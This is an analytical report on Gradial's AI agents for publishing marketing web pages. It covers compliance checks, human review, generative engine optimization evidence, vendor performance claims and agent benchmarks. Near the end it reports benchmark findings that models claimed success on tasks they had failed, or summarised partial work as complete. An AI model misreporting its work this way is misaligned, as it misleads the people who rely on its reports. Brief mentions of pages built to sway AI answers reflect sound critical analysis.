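| Requirement | Possible rule | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every savings banner has a disclaimer | Make the disclaimer a required field | A disclaimer for a different product |
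| The disclaimer uses approved wording | Accept only texts from a fixed list | An approved text that is now out of date |
| The rate is correct | Compare it with the bank's product records | A correct rate that lasts only three months |

The bank could put the first two rules in the contract, but it would need to add its own test for the third. Gradial tells teams to add tests for their policies and for accessibility. So the pale text on a photograph that held up the campaign page in the earlier example could also get through compilation, unless the customer had added a contrast test.

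None of these rules would establish that the headline is fair. That depends on what else is on the page, what readers will assume and, for a bank, what the law requires. Someone could write a rule that any rate lasting less than a year must have its end date beside it, and the build could then enforce it. But that rule wouldn't catch a misleading headline about something else, such as fees. The build can enforce a rule only after someone has thought of the problem and made the rule precise enough to test.

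A language model could judge the headline. On its product page *Run brand and compliance QA on every content change*, Gradial offers to apply a customer's brand and compliance standards to each change and leave the judgment calls to human reviewers. This kind of check might well catch the three-month rate, but it would rely on a judgment that could be wrong, so it would be a much weaker guarantee than a contract that always rejects an empty headline.

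### What Gradial leaves to people

In the white paper, Gradial writes that brand integrity "stops being a function of human review". This is reasonable for approved blocks and permitted colours, but a brand also depends on whether its promises are true. Gradial is more careful in its documentation, where it says that passing the automatic checks is "not the whole review". Before approval, reviewers should look for unintended changes, open the preview on different screen sizes, and follow their company's own content, legal, brand and release procedures. The same steps apply whether a person or an agent made the change.

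This is a good answer to the objection that software can't tell whether a sentence is true, provided the customer requires the review. ACI's separate steps let people stop a page at several points, but they don't guarantee that anyone looks at it. Gradial lists "obtain the required approval" among the guardrails a team might write into its project guidance, which makes it an instruction to the agent. The commands for landing a branch and activating a release use an access token and the current version numbers. They don't require a second person's sign-off, though a company could add that requirement around them. The `--activate` option stages and activates a release in a single step, with no pause to look at the finished site. Gradial's *Preview, Publish, and Roll Back* tells customers not to use it when they want a separate review.

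The bank could get a firmer guarantee by letting the agent edit branches but giving only employees the rights to land, promote and activate. Gradial recommends giving agents only the access a task needs. Its command reference does not explain how finely a customer can divide those rights, so anyone buying ACI for a regulated business should ask.

The amount of material to review is another difficulty. Gradial tells customers to check the base page and every targeted version before activation. If a company had a version of one page for each of 500 kinds of customer, checking them at two minutes each would take a reviewer almost 17 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its guidance for companies building agents, warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals"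 and recommends pausing for the riskier decisions. Gradial's *Human Oversight for Marketing AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that oversight works when people have real authority over the outcome and fails when they keep approving actions they can't inspect.

ACI should make selective review easier. It can show a reviewer which lines changed, and the compiler will already have caught missing fields and broken references. A bank could approve a spelling correction after a quick look and send any change to an interest rate to its lawyers. The bank would have to set up that distinction itself, since both edits are valid text under the contract.

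## Can faster publishing make a brand appear more often in AI answers?

Gradial argues that fast publishing wins customers as well as saving staff time. Its June announcement gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the "best health insurance for small businesses". That person gets a direct answer instead of a list of links, and won't consider an insurer the answer leaves out, however well the insurer ranks on Google. Gradial also says the AI models behind these answers "update constantly", so a company that takes three or four days to change a page will fall behind.

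Marketers call the work of getting a brand into these answers generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization (SEO), the work of ranking well on Google. Gradial added a GEO feature to its product in March 2026. Gradial's *Announcing GEO with execution built in* (2026) describes a loop of four steps. For the insurer, the software would first ask ChatGPT, Perplexity and other AI services a set of buyers' questions, and record which brands they name and which pages they cite. If the insurer were missing from answers about firms with fewer than ten employees, the software would propose a specific change, such as a paragraph on cover for very small firms. An agent would then draft the paragraph, send it through the insurer's usual approvals and put it in the CMS. Finally, the software would ask the same questions again.

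Gradial's *See what AI is saying about your brand* defines a brand's mention rate as how often AI answers name it, and its citation rate as how often they link to its pages. Gradial tracks both, and across 55 travel and hospitality brands it found an average mention rate of 43.3% and citation rate of 15.8%, so a brand can appear in many answers that don't link to it.

### How many people ask AI instead of searching?

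People are getting more of their information from AI, though the available figures measure different things. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in one year. The Pew Research Center found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link in it only 1% of the time. Page requests triggered by people's questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites.

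Many AI answers also appear inside Google's ordinary search results. Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and found very different estimates of how often this happens. One team saw AI summaries on 13.7% of trending searches but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions, while another saw them on 51.5% of a more representative sample. Because people can get these answers without leaving Google, the figures don't measure how many have replaced Google with AI. Gradial is right that AI answers matter to brands, but whether brands need to change their pages every few days depends on how an edit gets into an answer.

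### How an edit reaches an answer

Training is the slow way for new text to reach AI answers. A developer trains a language model on text collected up to some date, and the model then stays the same until the developer releases a new version. If the insurer edits a page today, only a model trained later can learn from it, usually after months. Even then, one new paragraph among billions of pages is unlikely to make much difference. The model is more likely to pick up the brand's general reputation.

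That reputation seems to matter a lot. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 AI answers to commercial questions over 90 days. In the larger of their two markets, US home internet, 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page. In separate experiments, changing only the brand names changed how the model ranked products with identical facts. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, found that household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant answers the first time they were measured, mid-sized brands in 44% and small ones in 11%. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells GEO software. Famous brands also have more pages for a chatbot to find, so training probably explains only part of that gap.

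Live retrieval is much faster. When a chatbot searches the web, it turns the question into search queries, fetches some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. Chen and colleagues measured the delay by giving AI services the addresses of test pages, changing the pages and asking again. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse stored copies, so their answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. If the insurer corrected a premium on Monday morning, a chatbot that already used the page would probably have the new figure by Tuesday or soon after. A new page could take longer because the chatbot would have to find it first.

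However, chatbots don't always search the web. In one study that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT answered without searching 57.8% of the time, and nothing a company published that week could have affected those answers. The study used a small set of Swiss questions, so the share may be quite different elsewhere.

Gradial's statement that the models "update constantly" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The answers do change constantly, and Gradial makes this more defensible claim in its March post. It cites a figure from Profound, another GEO company, that 40–60% of the sources in AI answers can change within a month. Independent research by Chen and Koudas also found high turnover. About 40% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website persisted after two weeks, and only 14% after ten weeks.

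But much of this turnover isn't caused by publishing. Chen and Koudas attribute the drift to the engines, which write new search queries for every answer. In the Swiss study, which compared answers from four engines over 45 days, two answers to the same question on different days shared only about 34–42% of their sources. Two answers within 24 hours overlapped about as little. Mentions of brands also seem steadier than citations of pages. Kumar found that brands that did nothing mostly kept the same visibility, which casts doubt on the idea that they must keep publishing to maintain it.

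Chatbots also cite plenty of old material. According to *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), the median age of cited content was 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. For pricing pages, the medians were 3.3 and 14.0 months. These ages are based on publication dates, which may not reflect later edits. Still, if half of what ChatGPT cites is more than eight months old, publishing a page three days late shouldn't put it at much of a disadvantage.

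Speed should matter more when a fact has changed or when a brand has no page on a subject. *What Gets Cited* (2026) lists recency among the "gatekeepers" that can rule a page out, along with topic match, price and position. A large company takes 4–6 weeks to make a new page, according to figures in AWS's customer story. Cutting that to a few days would give the insurer a chance of appearing about a month sooner, a much bigger gain than in Gradial's example of a quicker update.

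### Does rewriting a page work?

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and used 1,000 as a test set. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and asked it to write an answer with citations. Then they rewrote one of the five pages and tried again. They measured visibility as the share of the answer's words attributed to the page, giving earlier sentences more weight. An unaltered page had a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the widely repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Stuffing the page with keywords, an old SEO technique, lowered the share to 17.7%.

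The experiment showed a gain, but the model had already been given the page. A business also needs its page to be found, which the experiment didn't test.

Two years later, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test with more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. It covered product recommendations as well as factual questions, and measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after a rewrite. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best rewriting method moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average. Putting the unaltered product first in the list the model received moved it up 2.77 places. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

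Rewriting a page can even make it harder to find. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested the whole process, including the search. Martinez reports that, across 171,003 documents, rewriting only the main text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to be cited in the final answer.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. The researchers invented 80 brands and put six versions of a product from each on a public website. The original and its five rewrites had the same specifications and almost the same price. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the pages and rank the products. The version rewritten with a method called CORE ranked first for 66–76% of the brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance. CORE repeatedly revises its text based on how AI models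 rank it, and the researchers had also tuned it on ChatGPT's rankings. The simpler rewrites seldom ranked first, but on average they all ranked above the original.

Wording can clearly sway current chatbots. But the results were much less dependable for any one brand, since two chatbots picked the same winner only 49–66% of the time. Claude, which received the text without web access, usually put CORE last. The researchers again supplied the page addresses, so the chatbots didn't have to find the pages.

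Chen and Koudas studied pages that the engines found on their own. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Differences in what that search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. They also checked several popular GEO recommendations, and the table shows the difference in citations between pages with and without each feature.

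| Feature | Comparing pages across websites | Comparing pages of the same website |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions (FAQ) | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup (labels that tell software what the content is) | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The features look useful when different websites are compared because popular sites, which get more citations anyway, use them more. Gradial's March post recommends FAQs, clear authorship and structured content, so some of its advice may do little for a brand's visibility.

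Pages with a paragraph that closely matched the questions people asked got more citations than other pages of the same site. A page in the top sixth for this match got about 15.5% more citations than an average page. This is an association in data from small, cheap versions of the models, but it makes sense because a search has to connect the question with the page. It also fits the part of Gradial's feature that looks for questions a customer's site doesn't answer.

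Gradial's technical checks are well founded too. Some websites show part of their content only after the visitor's browser runs JavaScript. None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested could read such content. An insurer that displays its premiums this way could update them every day without a chatbot seeing them. Gradial checks for this fault, which it says it found at all 51 colleges and universities in one of its studies.

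However, Gradial's agents can change only the customer's own pages, and chatbots rely heavily on other people's. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* reports that 39.3% of ChatGPT's citations and 13.8% of Gemini's go to pages a brand controls. Kumar found that ranked lists of the "best" products were the most cited format, at about 21% of all citations. If a chatbot takes its answer from a magazine's list of health insurers, an insurer that wants to appear in the answer has to persuade the magazine to list it.

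### When every competitor does the same

Puerto and colleagues also tested what happens when rivals adopt the same method. They applied the two most successful rewriting methods to one document in a set of ten, then to more, until all ten had changed. The average gain fell steadily and approached zero at full adoption, as expected in a ranking, where a product can move up only if another moves down.

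Some companies could lose visibility. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page ranked fifth on Google gained 115.1% in visibility and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. That was one experiment with an old model, but it should worry Gradial's customers, since large companies often rank near the top already.

Publishing quickly also gives no insurer a lead if every large insurer can publish on the same day. Gradial says in its announcement that companies able to publish quickly will gain a "compounding advantage", but that depends on their competitors being slower. An insurer may still need the software to avoid falling behind, so GEO could be a good business for the companies selling it even if their customers gain little as a group.

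### Results from Gradial and its customers

Gradial says in its announcement that customers have seen better "AI search visibility", but it gives no figure and names no customer for this. The only before-and-after GEO result it appears to have published is for its own website. Hartford (2026) writes in *We Took Our GEO Mention Rate from 2% to 26%* that Gradial's mention rate rose from 2–3% to 26% in four weeks, on marketing software questions that Gradial had chosen itself.

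The rise was probably not chance, because Kumar found that mention rates were steady when brands did nothing. But Gradial doesn't report how many questions it used or how often it asked each one, and it had no comparison group. Hartford also says that a redesign of the whole site "did the heavy lifting". The GEO software helped decide what to change, but the redesign was already under way when the experiment began. The result is decent evidence that a small company can improve its visibility by rebuilding a weak website, but poor evidence that frequent updates help. A bank with thousands of established pages shouldn't expect a similar gain.

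Measuring whether changes to a website bring it more visits from AI systems requires a comparison group. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied the website of their own company, Glasp. In January 2026, Glasp began rewriting the titles of one group of pages as questions and adding short summaries that could stand alone as answers. It also created missing pages that AI systems had tried to open. By May, visits from ChatGPT to that group had grown 6.1-fold. Visits to the rest of the site, which Glasp had left alone, had grown 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT.

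Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimate that the changes multiplied visits by about 1.8, after allowing for earlier trends. When they repeated the calculation for dates when nothing had happened, they found jumps nearly as large often enough (p = 0.16) that they call their result suggestive. It is still among the better evidence that GEO brings in visitors, though the estimated effect is much smaller than the raw growth in visits.

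Gradial's method of asking the same questions before and after a change can also mislead. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each for two countries, collecting 60,000 responses within four days. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. If a chatbot mentions the insurer in 30% of its answers to a question, the insurer could easily appear in two out of ten answers before an edit and four out of ten afterwards, even if the edit did nothing.

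Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend testing many questions and measuring each one before and after the change. A Gradial customer could go further by choosing 200 questions, improving the pages for a random half, and checking whether mentions rose more for that half. This wouldn't be expensive for a company that already had the software, and it would be far more convincing than anything Gradial has published.

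### Does GEO make the answers worse?

People who ask a chatbot which insurer is best want a fair comparison, but GEO gives each insurer a way to bias the answer. Northwestern Medill reports that First Page Sage, a marketing firm, has about 70 web pages designed to convince AI platforms that it leads various industries. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, says if the criteria are good and seem "a little scientific", the platforms "really trust it". US Bank is a customer of both Gradial and First Page Sage.

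Some GEO methods encourage false claims. One of the five methods Kong and colleagues tested prompts a model to add compelling statistics, which can be hypothetical. An automated check flagged all 80 resulting descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". ChatGPT still ranked products first 10% of the time with these descriptions, compared with 2.5% with the honest originals.

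AI answers can also repeat false claims after the source articles are deleted. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles, some about a made-up concept, and deleted them on day 11. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still citing the concept when the test ended on day 15. A company that rushes out a mistake may therefore be unable to remove it from AI answers quickly.

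The usual reply is that accurate, current pages improve the answers. This is a good argument for facts about the company's own product. If an insurer has raised its premiums but its website still shows the old ones, a chatbot that relies on the site will mislead people until someone fixes the page. Using GEO to correct such errors helps readers as well as the brand. Gradial's GEO reports check for answers that misdescribe the customer, and according to Gradial's *Audit what AI answers say. Ship the fixes. Measure what changes*, the software sends ambiguous claims to a human reviewer.

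The reply is weaker when the page is about which product to choose. Martinez proposes four conditions for honest GEO: the facts are true, the evidence can be verified, the page contains no hidden instructions to the AI, and the company discloses its commercial interest and treats competitors fairly. An insurer's approval process should catch a false premium or an invented statistic. Its reviewers are less likely to check whether the page is fair to other insurers, because they work for this one. Even if every sentence they approve is true, a chatbot that relies on the page could still steer a small firm away from a cheaper policy.

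## How strong is the evidence that the agents save time and avoid errors?

Gradial markets its agents mainly as fast and accurate. The published results are good evidence that the agents remove most of the labour from repetitive page work, weaker evidence that finished pages reach the public sooner, and even weaker evidence that the agents avoid errors. All the results come from Gradial, its customers or its suppliers, and nobody has published the underlying data.

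Gradial's head of sales, Rocca (2025), wrote in *Discovering Agentic Energy in Marketing Campaigns* that Microsoft had cut the cost of its content operations by 40% and that an unnamed Fortune 500 company had finished a two-year website migration in four months. The table lists these figures with the other main claims.

| Result | Source | Baseline | What it measures | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
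| T-Mobile cut campaign execution time by 80–90%, with 99% accuracy | Axios, citing a T-Mobile manager | Not given | "Execution time", undefined | 5- to 10-fold |
| AWS cut page assembly to about ten minutes | AWS | Up to four hours | Building a page in the CMS | Up to 24-fold |
| "Up to 20x" efficiency | AWS and Gradial | Not given | Best case among customers | 20-fold |
| 99.9% accuracy at AWS and T-Mobile | AWS | No human error rate | Undefined | – |
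| Turnaround cut from ten days to same-day | Gradial | Ten days, customer unnamed | Time to complete a request | About 10-fold |
| 100% brand and WCAG compliance | Gradial | Not given | Undefined | – |
| Microsoft cut operating costs by 40% | Rocca | Not given | Cost of content operations | – |
| Migration finished in four months | Rocca | A two-year forecast | Length of the project | 6-fold |
| 35% and up to 50% gains from Nova | AWS | Unnamed other models | One AI model against others | – |

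The speedups follow from the time cuts, since an 80% cut makes the work five times as fast and a 90% cut makes it ten times as fast. The Nova figures don't belong with the rest because they concern Gradial's choice of model, not what a customer saves.

Other customers report similar gains. Gradial says on its home page that the chipmaker Micron cut authoring from four hours to 20 minutes, a 12-fold gain. Gradial (2026) also reports that Prudential creates web pages ten times faster, but gives no starting time. Software can plausibly fill in CMS fields many times faster than a person, and several large companies with different systems seem to have found this. But Gradial chose which customers to feature, and its "up to" figures describe the best of them.

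### Hours of work and days of waiting

The fullest example is a pilot at T-Mobile. Gradial (2026) says a large, complex campaign used to take 1,000 to 1,200 hours over a month, or six to eight people working full-time. With Gradial, it took about 80 hours, and people concentrated on quality checks. That is a cut of 92–93%, slightly above the range T-Mobile's manager gave Axios.

Gradial's *Agentic Marketing Operations* (2026) describes the same result as "a 90% improvement in time to market". But the hours measure labour, and Gradial hasn't published how many days passed between the brief and the launch. Eighty hours could be seven people working for a day and a half, or one person working for two weeks. If the campaign also had to wait for a lawyer, the agents could have reduced the hours of work without making the launch any earlier.

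Gradial adds that the agents took only about 30 minutes, excluding the checks. That would be 2,000 times faster than 1,000 hours, but the comparison is between people's labour and a computer's running time, and it leaves out the review. If the agents need half an hour and the whole job takes 80 hours, people's work accounts for almost all of that time. Faster agents would therefore save T-Mobile very little more time, and any large further saving would have to come from less checking.

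Gradial describes a second large job in its account of a panel discussion at its new headquarters, where one panelist said that updating 700 web pages for a product launch used to take 1,700 hours. With Gradial, the panelist said, it took 85 hours with human oversight, or 20 if fully automated. By those figures, the time per page with oversight fell from almost two and a half hours to about seven minutes, and oversight accounted for about three quarters of the 85 hours.

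AWS's result covers a narrower task. The 24-fold speedup compares the longest time it used to take to assemble a page, four hours, with a typical new time of ten minutes. Gradial has elsewhere put the old time at one to four hours, so a page that used to take one hour would have improved only sixfold. For the same customer, Gradial also reports a drop from ten hours to 30 minutes, which is a 20-fold speedup and probably counts more of the work. AWS doesn't say how many pages it timed, or whether the ten minutes include correcting the agent's mistakes.

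Saving three hours and 50 minutes on assembly shortens a four-week wait for a new page by only 2.4%. But AWS could save up to 38,000 hours of labour a year if it saved that much time on every new page.

The claim about ten-day turnaround bears most directly on waiting time. Gradial calls it "SLA turnaround", after the service-level agreement in which a team promises to complete requests within a certain time, so the figure may differ from the average time taken. Gradial also doesn't say whether the requests were for new pages or for small changes such as corrected phone numbers. Rocca makes a more extreme claim, that two days became two minutes. That leaves hardly any time for a person to approve the work, so the claim must describe either a very small edit or only the agent's part of the job.

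### Savings across a whole department

A marketing department also does work that agents can't take over. According to Gradial's account of the panel, the software saves T-Mobile about 95% of the time on about 70% of its day-to-day content updates. If that 70% is a share of working hours, the overall saving is 66.5%, and the department gets through its updates about three times as fast. This is much less than the 20-fold speedup that a 95% saving implies, but it would still be an excellent result, and it's more useful to a buyer because it includes the updates people still do by hand.

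T-Mobile apparently wants far more than a threefold gain. Gene McKenna of T-Mobile told the audience that he had to cut costs by 80% while increasing output tenfold, which would bring the cost of each change down to 2% of what it was. A manager with such a target has a strong reason to present the results well.

Rocca's 40% figure for Microsoft also covers a whole operation, which may be why it looks modest beside the others. Rocca doesn't say what period it covers or whether the costs include Gradial's own fees. Gradial repeated the figure in its May 2026 white paper, but called Microsoft "a global software company". The paper says customers' outcomes appear in third-party case studies, "not just internal claims", but it cites only Gradial's own blog for the 40% and the migration.

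The two years given for the migration were also a forecast. Nobody carried out the project in the old way, and the forecast may have been too long or too short, so the sixfold speedup could be wrong even if the four months are accurate.

### What does 99% accuracy mean?

None of the sources defines accuracy. It could mean the share of edits that match the request, of pages with no mistakes, of fields with the right content, or of pages that pass an automatic check. The sources also don't mention how often people make mistakes on the same work, so the figures can't show that agents make fewer mistakes.

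AWS gave an accuracy rate of 99.9% for T-Mobile in December 2025, and Axios reported 99% six months later. T-Mobile makes 20,000 changes to its site each year, according to McKenna, so it could expect 20 errors a year at the higher rate or 200 at the lower. It's more likely that the two figures measure different things, or that somebody rounded one of them, than that the agents' error rate rose tenfold in six months.

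Whether the 99.9% refers to records or pages matters even more. Suppose a page has 300 CMS records, in line with the "hundreds" that Chamrajnagar and Raman mention, and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole page is right is 0.999 to the 300th power, or about 74%, so about one page in four would contain a mistake. At 99% per record, only about one page in 20 would be entirely correct. If 99.9% refers to whole pages instead, the panelist's job of 700 pages would have had about one faulty page, which is very good.

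An accuracy figure also depends on whether errors were counted before or after human review. If an agent gets 80% of its edits right and reviewers catch 95% of the bad ones, only 1% of all edits are published with mistakes, so the published work is 99% accurate. T-Mobile's 80 hours of checking suggest that its figure may well describe the agents and reviewers together. That would be a fair measure of what the public sees, but it wouldn't justify letting the agents publish without review.

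The most detailed account of Gradial's own testing comes from Anthropic, one of its suppliers. *Gradial scales enterprise marketing execution with Claude Opus 4.7* describes a test in which Gradial gave several models 25 real tasks, from adding a compliance disclosure to building a full page. The leading models all got the content almost perfectly right but differed more on placement, such as putting a card inside the correct section of the page. An agent can therefore get the content right and still produce a page that someone has to fix.

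Twenty-five tasks may be enough to choose between models, but they are too few to establish a success rate like 99.9%. An agent that fails 11% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of completing all 25. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, Gradial would need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Anthropic also reports that bulk updates that took over 300 hours now take less than ten, "with perfect accuracy", but it doesn't say how many updates there were or who checked them.

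### Can every page meet the accessibility standard?

Gradial's claim of 100% WCAG compliance is the least plausible in the table. Gradial doesn't say who tested the pages, how many they tested, or which of the standard's three levels it means. A page can pass an automated test without meeting the whole standard.

*InterA11y* (2026) cites earlier research in which widely used automatic checkers together covered only a sixth of the WCAG criteria. WAVE, one of the best known, covered 13 of 86. Checkers find a larger share of actual failures, probably because the easily detected ones are common. According to *Flow-A11y* (2026), rule-based scanners reliably detect about 30–57% of the failures on real websites. If a site has 1,000 failures and the team fixes all those a scan detects, the next scan will report no problems, although about 430 to 700 failures remain.

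A good scanner is still useful. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes how university staff used one called axe-core to find and fix more than 1,000 problems on over 300 pages, with no false alarms. But their tests couldn't check whether an image's description was correct or whether a page's reading order made sense. Text over a background image was also difficult to test. A fault of this last kind, a pale headline over a photograph of the sky, delayed the campaign page in the earlier example.

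Gradial may do better than a rule-based scanner, because it also uses Claude to check pages against WCAG 2.2. A language model can detect a mismatch between a photograph and its description. It can also miss faults, so passing its check doesn't prove that a page meets the standard either. A proper evaluation normally includes people testing the page with assistive technology such as a screen reader.

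One panelist at Gradial's event argued, more defensibly, that the agents apply the same accessibility rules every time, whereas busy people forget. This should reduce simple faults such as missing descriptions. The same argument applies to brand compliance. Each company writes its own brand rules, so 100% compliance could truthfully mean that every page passed the company's written rules.

Gradial has used "100%" loosely elsewhere. Its T-Mobile story lists "100% confidence in governed execution" as a result, but a Gradial customer page labels the 100% for T-Mobile a "quality target". The WCAG figure may likewise have started as a goal.

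### Who vouches for the results?

AWS, which published the case study with the 20x and 99.9% figures, is both a customer and a supplier of Gradial. Anthropic is also a supplier, and neither company has much reason to publish a disappointing result.

The case study may also be less independent than it looks. Its figures of 1,700 hours for a seasonal campaign, 20x efficiency and 99.9% accuracy all match the panelist's story about 700 pages. The 20x matches because 1,700 divided by 85 is exactly 20, though it could instead come from AWS's own pages. But at least the 1,700 hours, which AWS presents as a general figure for large companies, probably came from one job at one customer. Gradial then cited the AWS case study as "the proof" of what its software can do.

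Prudential Financial, the American insurer that AWS names as a Gradial customer, has a financial link to Gradial through PruVen Capital, which invested in Gradial's last three rounds. Prudential was the only outside investor in PruVen's first fund of $300 million, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented it. Coverager's *PruVen Capital closes new fund* reports that Prudential was also the lead investor in the second, alongside several other financial companies. Prudential has a stake in both funds, though which one bought the Gradial shares isn't public.

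PruVen Capital's investment in Gradial probably matters little to Prudential financially. The fund said at its launch that it would put at most $30 million into any one company, when Prudential was managing more than $1.5 trillion. The fund makes its own investment decisions, but it promised startups access to experts inside Prudential, so Gradial may have reached Prudential more easily than an ordinary vendor would. Prudential's decision to become a customer is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the same decision by an unconnected company. DLA Piper, Gradial's investor and legal adviser, has published no performance figures of its own.

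T-Mobile is the most useful source, because it has no known financial tie to Gradial. News outlets disagreed about whether the 80–90% figure came from T-Mobile. SiliconANGLE wrote that it "comes from the startup", while The Next Web attributed it to a T-Mobile executive. Axios, which published it first, names Nick Pappas, a senior director at T-Mobile. Gradial also quotes Pappas as saying it is achieving his goal of cutting time to market by "80% plus". The claim is almost certainly T-Mobile's, though Gradial may have passed it on to reporters. Pappas is in a good position to know, but the figure also makes the kind of operation he runs look successful.

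### How do agents perform in independent tests?

No independent test of Gradial's software appears to be public, but researchers have tested AI agents on similar work. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business programs, tested agents on tasks in marketing and five other fields across 47 simulated applications. The agents had to find the right commands themselves, follow company policies and ignore misleading records. A task counted as complete only if all the right data ended up in the right places.

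In April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Anthropic credits the same model with Gradial's nearly perfect content and bulk updates. Both results can be true because Shepard and Salimans deliberately made their tasks hard. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even a small, cheap model scored 97%. When Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which commands to use, small models also completed around 80–100% of the difficult tasks. Gradial's harness gives its models similar help. High accuracy on repetitive updates is therefore credible, but it is little evidence of how well the agents would handle a vague request that involves several systems.

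The models have also improved quickly. Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* gives 18% as the best marketing score on April 21, 2026. The best on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is now 68%, by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Any verdict on Gradial based on the spring models is probably too harsh, though someone still needs to check the work of an agent that fails about a third of its tasks.

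In April, Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, and rival models did this even more often. Models given a list of items often handled only some of them, then wrote a summary as if they had finished. In a price update covering 700 pages, that could leave 40 pages with the old price and a report that everything was up to date. Gradial can guard against this by having ordinary software count the changed pages, which is one reason a test of a model on its own may underrate a finished product.

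Two other tests cover ordinary office work. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 420 tasks, each within a single business function such as finance or legal affairs, but none in marketing. One task was to find the head of the design department, identify that person's main email account and turn on an out-of-office message. Across 124 combinations of model, harness and tools, the success rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built from real sessions in which employees had used agents. The best of 32 combinations scored 0.663 out of 1.

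*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter test, based on 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%.

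Most of these projects require much more than copying approved text into a CMS, so an agent could fail many of them and still update prices without errors. They are more like the original page designs that Gradial says need several attempts. The index also excludes projects that involve dealing with a client, which cause much of the delay in marketing departments.

### A trial that would settle it

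Gradial suggests that prospective customers run a 60-to-90-day pilot on one troublesome workflow and measure how much faster it gets. This is sensible, but a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The team might choose easier pages for the pilot, or work faster because managers are watching.

A company could fix this by sorting each request as it arrives into small edits, pages based on a template or original designs, then assigning it at random to Gradial or the usual process. At T-Mobile's rate of 20,000 changes a year, a 90-day trial would cover about 4,900 requests, or roughly 2,450 for each method. That is enough to test the accuracy claims, because Gradial's half would contain about 25 faulty changes at 99% accuracy and only two or three at 99.9%.

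The company would need to record several things for every request:

- the time from the first ticket to the live page, including waiting
- all the staff hours, including setting up the software, reviewing its work and correcting mistakes
- the errors before human review and the errors that reached the public, with a note of how serious each was
- the full cost, including Gradial's fees

The people counting errors shouldn't know which method produced a page. They could follow the Remote Labor Index and ask whether a reasonable client would accept the work. For accessibility, people who use screen readers could test a random sample of pages from each group. Gradial's results would have to include requests that its agents abandoned or that a person had to finish. Otherwise, leaving the hard work to people would make the agents look better.

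Randomly assigning half the requests to the agents would shorten the staff's queue, so the usual process would speed up too and Gradial's advantage would look smaller than it is. The company could avoid this by switching the whole department between the two methods in randomly chosen weeks, though it would need a longer trial.

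## Who is responsible when an agent publishes for a bank or a health insurer?

The bank or insurer is legally responsible for its advertising in nearly every case, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Gradial says in its documentation, *Regulatory compliance*, that it doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulatory regime and that final review and sign-off stay with the customer. But its marketing page, *Transform financial content workflows with always-on compliance*, says goodbye to "weeks-long legal and regulatory review chains" and argues that long approval chains leave more room for error.

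The argument behind this is that software doesn't overlook rules the way busy people do. A customer can have Gradial check that a disclosure appears in the right place, that offer conditions match the approved text exactly, and that no page makes a claim the lawyers have ruled out. Gradial runs these checks on every output instead of a sample, so it checks the three-hundredth page as thoroughly as the first.

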